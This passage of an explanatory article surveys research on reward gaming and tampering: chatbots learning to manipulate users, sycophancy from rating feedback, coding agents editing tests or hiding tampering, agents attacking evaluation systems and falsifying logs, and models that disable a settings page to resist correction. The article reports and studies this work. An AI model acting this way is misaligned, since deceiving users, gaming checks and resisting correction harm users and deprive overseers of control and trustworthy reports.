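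Public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language did not reveal much either. When Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through them, training often had no effect on the scores, even when all users rewarded harmful replies. With 2% susceptible users, the trained models scored the same as the original model. This is what one would expect if the behaviour depends on cues that the test questions don't contain. A developer would have a better chance of finding the behaviour by inspecting conversations from training, which outside testers usually can't see.

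### Attempts to remove the behaviour

Williams and colleagues first tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. This reduced it only a little, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, but it improved the models' benchmark scores. A developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the therapy chatbot was safer, even though it was still encouraging susceptible users to harm themselves.

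The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to read each conversation and filter out the harmful ones before they could serve as good examples. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, and a five-point scale, with anything scoring above 2 removed. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently the best.

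In the booking task, filtering changed how the chatbot manipulated users. The filter caught false claims that a booking had gone through, so the chatbot stopped making them and learned instead to discourage users from booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, and a real user would find it harder to detect than a missing ticket.

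Filtering failed for a different reason in the therapy and political tasks. The filter recognised and removed most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline examples that remained. A stricter filter might remove some of those too, but in this kind of task the ratings keep rewarding whatever is closest to the filter's cutoff.

The researchers also let one of the therapy models write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, and often showed a willingness to deceive users for their supposed benefit. Models' written reasoning doesn't always reflect how they arrive at an answer, so this is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate. It does suggest that asking the model to think about the user's wellbeing would not have prevented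 the behaviour, because the model was already justifying harmful advice on those grounds.

Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated users to reward harm, so we can't tell from their study how many real users would. The chatbot might also have exploited quirks of the model playing its users, especially since the two were usually copies of the same model. The researchers call the action-advice set-up unrealistic, but they argue that training can produce harmful behaviour even if only a small minority of users reward it. Some users do so because they like having their opinions confirmed, while others rate a conversation before its bad effects appear or can't see what the assistant did. The booking task is the most convincing of the four, because a user who can't see the error would probably be pleased to hear that the booking had gone through.

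### When raters judge well and the bias still grows

Training can also amplify an unwanted trait without misleading anybody. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) starts from the fact that developers usually build preference data from the model's own answers. Raters record which of two answers is better, but not why. If the better answers also tend to promote a particular brand, the data will seem to show that raters like the brand.

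The reward model learns from these comparisons by giving each answer a score r. It models the probability that raters choose answer y over answer z as

σ(r(y) − r(z))

where σ is the sigmoid function. Suppose r = a × quality + b × keyword, where quality and keyword are each either 1 or 0. If every chosen answer is good and contains the keyword, and every rejected answer is poor and lacks it, the difference in scores is always a + b. The raters cared only about quality, which means b should be 0, but the data determine only the sum. Any positive b then rewards the assistant for using the keyword.

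Hahm and colleagues built their starting model to have this correlation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, to respond to requests containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 stood in for most of the raters. When two answers were otherwise similar, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time.

In 41.21% of the resulting comparisons, the chosen answer contained "AI" and the rejected answer did not, while the reverse was true in only 0.12%. In a survey with human raters, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's choices scored the answer containing "AI" higher in 76.9% of new pairs with similar content.

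The researchers then optimised the model against these preferences using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains the model on the reward model's scores, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 0.194 to 1.00. Best-of-16 selection, which leaves the model unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers, raised it from 0.20 to 0.60. It also amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola, and a tendency towards self-preservation.

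These numbers depend on the built-in link between quality and bias. Best-of-16 raised the bias rate from 11.0% to 33.2% when biased answers were only slightly better, and didn't raise it at all when the two kinds of answer were about equally good. Hahm and colleagues also trained two models without the built-in link, using a reward model derived from the biased data. The bias rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These increases are smaller, but they show that biased data can carry the trait from one model to another.

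Four independent reward models, none of which rewarded the keyword itself, still selected biased answers more often as the number of candidates grew, because the biased answers really were better. Methods for making reward models more robust reduced the bias but also the gains in quality. Two of them held the bias rate to 0.59 and 0.67, but the resulting models beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons, compared with more than 90% for a method that let the bias rate reach 1.00.

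Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces such a link by itself. They point to some evidence that it could, including an earlier finding that reward models trained on truthfulness data can pick up a political slant. In their experiment, unlike with the nudge, the raters were right about which answers were better, and nobody flattered or deceived them. So neither making people harder to fool nor collecting only honest ratings would remove this problem.

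### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case from a deployed assistant is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

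In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

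OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Neither statement describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The episode is therefore good evidence that a developer trained a model on such ratings and the model turned out sycophantic, but weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed.

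The failure of the checks is better documented. Before release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and saw good results in their ratings, their preferences between answers, and how much they used it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. Because ratings were now part of both the training and the test, a model that had learned to please people would naturally do well on the test.

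### Do people rate harmful answers higher?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared people's reactions to advice that took their side and advice that didn't. The researchers first found that, across 11 existing models, assistants endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The assistants also took the writer's side in 51% of the Reddit posts they were given where the forum's community had decided the writer was in the wrong.

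In three experiments, 2,405 people either imagined themselves in a dispute or discussed one from their own lives. In the live experiment, which was closest to ordinary use, 800 people described a real conflict to a chatbot over eight rounds of conversation. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. Across all three experiments, people rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher.

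Training responds to any consistent difference in ratings, even a gap of 9% or the single point by which a nudge beats helping in a one-day job. The weak-correlation experiment by Hahm and colleagues supports this, since selecting answers tripled a bias even though the biased answers were only slightly better.

The comparison does exaggerate the choice a developer faces. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the study, reports that one version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Few people would design an assistant that always disapproves. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

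In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed everyday matters with an objective assistant, an ordinary one, or one of two sycophantic ones. On a five-point scale for respect, the objective assistant averaged 3.66 and the most sycophantic one 4.47. But the ordinary assistant scored significantly higher than the objective one and did not differ significantly from either sycophantic version. People seem to have marked the objective assistant down more than they rewarded extra flattery. The number of exchanges was similar for all four assistants, despite the differences in ratings.

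*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, provides evidence from ordinary use of the company's assistant, Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, hand over moral judgements, or let Claude make important personal decisions for them. In one example, Claude repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that they were the victim of an organised conspiracy. In another, it wrote romantic messages that users sent word for word.

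Severe cases were rare in a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. The most common kind, the potential to distort the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe problems of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern held across subjects, so more generous ratings for conversations about relationships could not alone explain it.

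Ratings fell when users realised that something had gone wrong. Conversations with signs that the user had actually acted or judged against their own values had a thumbs-up rate well below average. Those signs often included regret, such as a user writing "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. But when the user had come to believe something false, the rate stayed above average, presumably because the user didn't know it was false. Users can therefore give a low rating for a harm they notice before rating, but they reward the assistant for one they never notice.

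We can't tell from this study how the same users would have rated a better answer. People who want confirmation may also tend to give more thumbs-up. Users chose whether to rate, and another Claude model classified the conversations, with some errors. Still, unlike in the laboratory experiments, the ratings came from real people who had chosen to use the assistant.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, the kind of reward model used in training Claude, would favour these answers. They wrote 360 requests designed to invite harmful replies, sampled 32 answers to each, and selected among them with a preference model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selection barely changed the share of harmful answers. This preference model therefore didn't strongly share the bias seen in users' ratings, but it didn't correct the problem either.

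### From a higher rating to a lasting change

In the ratings example, a first-day nudge adds 50 points, 45 of which arrive after the day the assistant sends it, so most of the incentive comes from permanently changing the user. The evidence so far is mostly about the immediate effect, which accounts for the other five points. Cheng and colleagues asked for ratings and intentions right after one conversation, and Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations one at a time without following users. Enjoying flattery during a conversation doesn't necessarily change what a person wants afterward.

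An assistant can also change what people think without a matching gain in its ratings. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, some participants believed that a person had written the advice and others believed that an AI had. Those who believed an AI had written it rated it lower, but it changed their view of the dispute just as much. A study that measures only ratings would miss this effect.

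Some newer studies measure people's preferences directly. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. The researchers asked right after the conversation and acknowledge that the effect may only reflect what was freshest in people's minds. They worked with OpenAI to design a month-long study of daily use to find out whether the effect lasts.

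*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people through 12 sessions over three weeks and reports the effect in its title. This is closer to the lasting effect of a nudge, although it concerns how people feel about each other rather than how they rate an assistant. If talking to friends becomes less satisfying, an assistant could seem better by comparison from then on, without flattering the user again.

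## Do AI agents interfere with the tests and code that score them?

When an assistant works as an agent, taking many steps on a computer to write software or analyse data, its feedback often comes from a program that scores the result by running tests. The agent cannot flatter this program, but if it can edit files and run commands, it may be able to access the tests, the scoring code or the expected answers.

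Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts names, and three tests compare its output with the correct order. The agent could write code that recognises the three test lists and prints stored answers. This is reward gaming, because it exploits a weak test. The agent could also rewrite the tests to accept any order, which is reward tampering, because it changes the scoring process. Less obviously, the agent could return an object built to count as equal to anything. The tests would then run as written but receive false information, which Everitt and colleagues classify as input tampering. In all three cases, the agent gets full marks without giving the user a working program.

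### From flattery to editing a reward function

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a language model that had learned to cheat in minor ways would go on to tamper with its reward without being trained to do so. They built a series of environments, each with a more serious opportunity to cheat than the last. Early on, the model could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. Later, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. The final environment, which the researchers never used for training, gave the model access to a version of its own code, including the function that calculated its reward.

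Models that had learned to flatter users went on to alter checklists, and models that had learned to alter checklists sometimes rewrote the reward function. They did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those the model also hid the tampering. A model with only ordinary helpfulness training never tampered in 100,000 trials, which gives 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 3 in 100,000. The rate in the models that had learned to alter checklists was about 46 times that limit, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

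One trial in 728 is rare, but, as with the nudge, training can strengthen an action that happens only occasionally. If the researchers had continued training in the final environment, a successful edit would have earned a very high reward, so edits would probably have become more common.

The researchers also tried to remove the tampering. Training with a preference model that favoured helpful, honest and harmless answers did not significantly change how often the model tampered. Training away the sycophancy from the early stages substantially reduced both tampering and attempts to hide it, but the model still tampered more than one that had never gone through the curriculum. A developer who noticed and corrected only the sycophancy would therefore have left some of the more serious behaviour in place.

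This was tampering in the strict sense, because the model changed the code that scored it. No earlier stage had rewarded that edit, so a narrow habit can't explain it. The model may have been seeking reward, or it may have learned a broader habit of altering any file that recorded its performance, such as a checklist or a reward function. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers had also made it easier for the model to discover that it could tamper, by telling it that it was in training and giving it a private scratchpad for planning. They made no claim about how often models in everyday use would do the same.

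### Cheating learned in real training environments

Anthropic's follow-up, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), replaced the artificial curriculum with more realistic training. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Anthropic had used these environments to develop Claude. The model learned to falsify what the scorer received so that failing programs appeared to pass their tests.

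The cheating then spread to situations unrelated to passing tests. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so.

Strict instructions not to cheat during training made the model more likely to sabotage and lie. When the researchers instead told the model that cheating was acceptable in these environments, it still learned to cheat but showed far less of the other misbehaviour.

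This is probably because a flawed test rewards cheating regardless of the instructions. If the instructions forbid cheating, each successful cheat is also an act of disobedience and training reinforces both, whereas if they allow it, the model can earn the same reward by doing something its developers have said they accept. Permission therefore limits what else the model learns from cheating, but it doesn't fix the test or stop the cheating.

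The IBTimes headline quotes the model's reasoning about maximising reward, which is some evidence that it was seeking reward, but the hints had already introduced that idea. A desire for high scores wouldn't by itself explain why the model helped malicious actors, and neither would a narrow habit of cheating on tests. The effect of the instructions suggests that the model learned something more general about how it was supposed to behave.

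Preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, supports this. They trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat on rewards but didn't demonstrate it. The models then cheated more or less, depending on the documents. Since this training never rewarded cheating, the change must have come from the documents' descriptions of assistants like them.

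### What METR found in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's researchers set out to produce cheating, but METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks, found it while trying to measure something else. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in scoring code or subverting the task set-up. The models showed that they knew users didn't want this, and they disavowed cheating when asked. Misunderstanding the task therefore didn't cause the cheating, but the models could still have learned it as a habit while knowing it was unwanted.

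In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated often enough to spoil the measurement. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counted as cheating both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task did not allow.

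To see why this matters, suppose an agent attempts ten tasks of the same length. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if the cheats count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. Leaving them out gives four successes in six attempts, or 67%. The first method puts tasks of this length beyond the agent's 50% horizon, while the other two put them within it. METR faced the same choice with GPT-5.6 Sol:

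| How METR treated cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Discarding the cheats left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, hence the enormous interval. METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. Other benchmark results and the long-term trend led it to believe that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

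In one of METR's two examples of cheating, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In the other, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Both exploited badly protected tests without changing the scoring process. The post doesn't establish whether the model cared about its score. METR also says that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats, as would be expected if cheating were a habit that depends on context.

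Stronger evidence that agents are interested in the score itself comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the same title that the agents had already found a way to cheat and were trying to make the scorer accept the results. They tried to tamper with logs as part of this effort, so they were trying to falsify the record of what they had done as well as exploit a weak test.

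The agents coordinated their work on an unfamiliar scorer for several days and adapted their actions to get their answers accepted, which a fixed habit explains poorly. But a test score doesn't normally update the model being tested, so pursuing a high score is different from pursuing the reward used in training.

Anthropic's models also attacked outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Anthropic wrote in its September assessment of the attacks that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It also said that cheating during reinforcement learning becomes harder to reduce as models advance. The company is trying to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour, and has added a pre-release test that gives models a faulty security challenge with no permitted solution.

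### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

Several measurements of current models use tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks, takes problems from two established benchmarks and changes their tests so that no correct program can pass. A high score therefore proves cheating, whatever the agent intended. *Truthgate* (2026) notes that frontier models often pass these tests by modifying them, redefining equality or writing code for the particular test cases. The pass rate thus includes both tampering with the tests and gaming them.

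*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes two types of task that an honest agent can't pass. In the first type, one expected value in the tests is wrong, and in the second, an added check contradicts an existing one. The strictest version of the instructions tells the model to report tests that conflict with the specification and not to modify them, so an honest agent can still do something useful. The researchers had to remove 54 of 348 tasks of the first type and 66 of 348 of the second from the larger benchmark because the benchmark's own changes had broken the test files, and an agent that edits a broken file may only be trying to repair it.

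Anthropic's figures for its own impossible coding tasks show how much instructions matter. The Mythos Preview figures below come from *Reward Hacking*, which summarizes Anthropic's system card for the model (a report on its capabilities and safety). The Opus 4.7 figures come from All Things How. The two sources' figures for Opus 4.6 match.

| Claude model | Cheated with no special instruction | Cheated when told not to |
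|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 was no more honest than Opus 4.6 by default, but it responded much better to the instruction. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, a prompt against cheating even increased Opus 4.6's cheating rate, from 24.0% with a neutral prompt to 31.6%. The same change reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%.

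A model that always pursued the highest score should not change its behaviour so much because of a sentence in the prompt. The coding results therefore fit a learned, context-dependent habit better than reward seeking. They don't rule out reward seeking, though, because a model could infer from that sentence that its evaluator will penalise cheating.

To find out whether an agent games a test or changes it, researchers have to watch the test files as well as the score. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents opportunities both to hard-code test answers and to edit the test files. They looked for cheating in three ways:

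- They ran extra tests that the agent had not seen, which a program with stored answers would fail.
- They asked a language model to judge the agent's code.
- They checked whether the agent had edited the test files.

The language-model judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. A program written without cheating can also fail a hidden test because of a bug, so failure alone doesn't prove cheating. Gabor and colleagues saw explicit cheating by two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misaligned behaviour by both of them and Google's Gemini CLI.

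*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) tests agents on research tasks. The agent can read the scorer in its workspace and, in some conditions, edit it. A separate evaluator then recalculates the result on data the agent can't reach. If the two scores disagree, the researchers know the first is misleading. They can also compare the read-only and editable conditions to see what difference the ability to edit the scorer makes.

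### How often agents cheat when honest work is possible

Impossible tasks exaggerate how often an agent would cheat in ordinary use, because honest work can't succeed on them. The rate is much lower on long engineering tasks that have real solutions. *OWE-Bench* (2026) tested fourteen models on such tasks and found attempts to exploit the scoring in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%). Language models read every trial, and people checked every case included in the count. Argon had the highest rate, 5.3%, but ranked in the middle of the leaderboard, so cheating was not limited to the weakest models.

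Some of these attempts were tampering. One model edited the tool that collected its changes, to hide work outside the permitted files. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the benchmark checks solutions with its own clean copies of the source and checking code. Counting attempts of all kinds, eight earned some reward, and setting those scores to zero lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points.

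The agents attempted to tamper, but no successful tampering was found. Training on such tasks would not reward attempts that never raise the score, though the same attempts might raise it on a less protected test. If the 1.3% attempt rate applied independently to each task, an assistant would have about a 73% chance of attempting at least one exploit in 100 tasks.

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, reports much larger differences between models. It measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, so models from one developer can differ as much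 as models from rival companies.

In these rates, Gray Swan counts both tampering with the scorer and other ways of crossing a boundary to finish a task (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. That agent did harm to complete its task, but it didn't tamper with whatever was measuring its success.

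### When the measured rate falls to zero

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported the largest improvement between two successive models. Researchers selected security problems that were extremely hard or impossible and hid an easier route to the answer in the surrounding test equipment, which the agent had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the equipment in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs.

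The forbidden route led to an answer without changing how the scorer worked, so this is gaming, though of a kind that requires attacking a system. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks but had not built training environments to match this test, so the result is some evidence that penalties in one setting can discourage cheating in another. OpenAI cautions that the test covers two planted services in unusually difficult challenges, and that a rate of zero there doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

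OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff with both models. It flagged minor or moderate misbehaviour in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol, and reward hacking was among the categories that declined. This evidence is weaker than the count of attacks because OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information there, so some of the decline could come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning.

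METR had anticipated this difficulty in June. It found Sol's overt cheating partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer such tendencies, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

Written reasoning can sometimes show that a model is thinking about its score. OpenAI calls reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model "metagaming", and uses a language model to search for it. OpenAI found less of it in the replayed tasks than in the security test, where Astra seemed mostly to wonder whether the task was intentionally impossible. Metagaming also increased slightly during training, though this varied between sets of tasks. A model can think about a grader without acting to please it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its monitor can't establish that the reasoning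 caused the behaviour.

A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage, and the model mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo observed low rates of misbehaviour but concluded that they were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given these mentions and the three days it had for testing.

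## Can an assistant be built to gain nothing from changing its reward function?

Developers can try to keep an agent away from its reward function by isolating or encrypting it. Everitt and colleagues (2021) doubt this will work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They instead look for objectives under which the agent gains nothing by changing the function.

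An ordinary reward maximiser has a lot to gain from changing its reward function, as *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves under its assumptions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such an agent might behave well until it could stop people from reversing the change.

### Scoring the future with the current function

An assistant could judge any change to its reward function by its current one. This idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its goals, but does so only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile by its present goals. Daniel Dewey and others later discussed similar designs, and Everitt and colleagues call the general principle current-reward-function optimisation.

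Let Θₜ be the reward function in force at time t, and R(Sₜ; Θₜ) the reward it gives to state Sₜ. At time k, a standard agent maximises the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

An agent that follows Schmidhuber's principle maximises the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

For each plan, this agent predicts the states that would follow, scores them all with its current reward function, Θₖ, and adds up the scores. Changing the function later can't raise the total directly, because the later function doesn't appear in the sum. The agent can't change Θₖ itself, because Θₖ was fixed before it acted.

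In the ratings example, the reward function is the standard by which the user rates a day. Before any nudge, the user rates helping 6 and a nudge 2. The assistant may know that a nudged user would add 5 to every rating, but it scores its plans by the user's current standard. Helping every day scores 60, and nudging on the first day and then helping scores 56, so the assistant helps. If it had already nudged the user by accident, the current standard would give 11 for helping and 7 for another nudge, and it would still help.

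*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it send a command that replaces its reward function with one that always returns 1. If the agent scores the future with whatever function it will hold then, sending the command is optimal, because no plan can earn more than 1 at any step. If it scores the future with its current function and foresees that its future self would have no reason to win at chess, it doesn't send the command.

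### What the agent does about a change it can foresee

People sometimes need to change an agent's reward function, and the agent then starts working towards something else. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, for example, an agent might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then have to remove them because its function now rewards diamonds. This is called time-inconsistency. Whether an agent takes it into account when planning has a large effect on how the agent treats corrections.

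Suppose an assistant books one trip a day for ten days. Its reward function gives 1 for a train and 0 for a flight, but the user wants flights and will correct the function at the end of the first day. The assistant could book a train on the first day and let the user make the correction, or it could spend that day disabling the settings page or installing a permanent new function that gives 5 for any booking.

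| First day | Standard agent | Agent that plans for the change | Agent that ignores the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a train and accept the correction | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Disable the settings page | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Install a function that gives 5 for any booking | 45 | 4.5 | 9 |

The standard agent scores each day with the reward function in place that day, so it installs the generous function. The other two agents score every day with the original function, which gives reward only for trains.

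The agent that plans for the change predicts that it will book nine flights after the correction. Its current function gives no reward for those flights, so accepting the correction scores only 1. It also rejects the generous function, which would give it no reason to prefer trains (the 4.5 assumes that it would then book them half the time). It disables the settings page, and the user gets nine unwanted train journeys.

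The agent that ignores the change plans as if it would keep booking trains whatever happened to its reward function. By that reasoning, it would lose a day by interfering and gain nothing, so it accepts the correction and books flights from the second day on. This works even if the agent knows its behaviour will change, as long as its objective leaves that fact out of the calculation.

Everitt and colleagues found the same difference in their gridworld, where the reward function starts out wrongly favouring rocks. An optimal agent that plans for the change avoids both the user and the tiles that alter its function, and gathers rocks. An optimal agent that ignores the change neither avoids the user nor alters the tiles, and gathers diamonds as intended. The layout helps, because the user's tile is directly below the agent's starting position and there is a wall to the right. The agent would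 have to make a detour to avoid being corrected, and it has no reason to make one.

The 2016 paper proves general versions of these results. If an agent plans for changes and starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by its original function. The designer doesn't have to penalise self-modification, so the agent can still make harmless improvements such as running faster. But it will resist attempts to correct a mistaken function. It may also modify itself to stop learning what people value, or to stop exploring, if learning or exploring would lower its expected score.

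The paper proves only that an agent that ignores changes to its reward function is indifferent to making them. In the booking example, interfering took a day's work. If it took no work, all three plans would score 10, and the agent might choose any of them. It could damage its own code by accident because its objective gives it no reason to be careful. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

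A designer may make this choice without realising it by picking a particular learning algorithm. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will choose the best available action afterwards, so the agent may ignore changes to its later behaviour. Some versions of another algorithm, SARSA, learn from the action the agent actually takes next, so the agent may take such changes into account.

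### Three assumptions about the reward function

These results depend on assumptions that Everitt and colleagues represent as missing arrows in their causal diagrams:

- The function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect it, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- The function is state-based, so the reward for a future state doesn't depend on which function the agent holds at that time. A function that gave the assistant a bonus for still preferring trains next week would break this assumption.
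- The function is uninformative about how the world will develop. A user might switch the assistant from trains to flights because of a rail strike, in which case the correction also carries news. An agent might then provoke corrections to see what it could learn from them.

Under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal that an agent that plans for changes can have concerning its reward function is to preserve it. An agent that ignores changes has no instrumental goal concerning its reward function. This result requires only the first two assumptions, because the agent plans as if it would never see its later reward functions and so can't expect to learn anything from them.

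### Giving the function false information

The assistant in the ratings example scored nudging at 56 because the reward function was the user's standard for judging a day. If the function is instead a program that reads the number on the rating form, a nudge leaves the program unchanged but gives it higher numbers to read. The current function then scores the plan at 106, so the assistant nudges again. Scoring the future with the current function prevents the assistant from gaining by changing the function, but it can still gain by changing what the function reads.

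Ring and Orseau's delusion box, an extreme case of input tampering, is a function that replaces each observation from the world with another. The agent chooses this function as part of its action. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) sets out their argument in terms of P, the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists. With a working box, the agent receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so trying to use it is worth at least P. If honest work earns an average of r, declining the box is worth at most rP + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once P is greater than 1/(2 − r). If honest work earns 0.6, this threshold is about 71%, and the agent can become more certain by exploring.

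Other simple goals don't reliably avoid the problem. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports that an agent rewarded for correct predictions would use the box too, because the box's output is easier to predict than the world. An agent that seeks new knowledge might prefer real observations to those produced by code it supplied itself, but that goal is too specialised for most assistants.

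Everitt and colleagues built a small version of the delusion box into their gridworld. The agent sees only four tiles at a time and receives reward for the diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can visit a certain tile to add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four tiles in its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

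This agent navigates using the same view that its reward function evaluates, so faking that view makes it harder for the agent to find its way around. This drawback disappears when the agent and the reward function get their information separately. That is usually the case for a personal assistant, which can read the calendar and inbox directly while the user relies on its summary. It can therefore mislead the user without losing any information itself.

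### Rewards that depend on history

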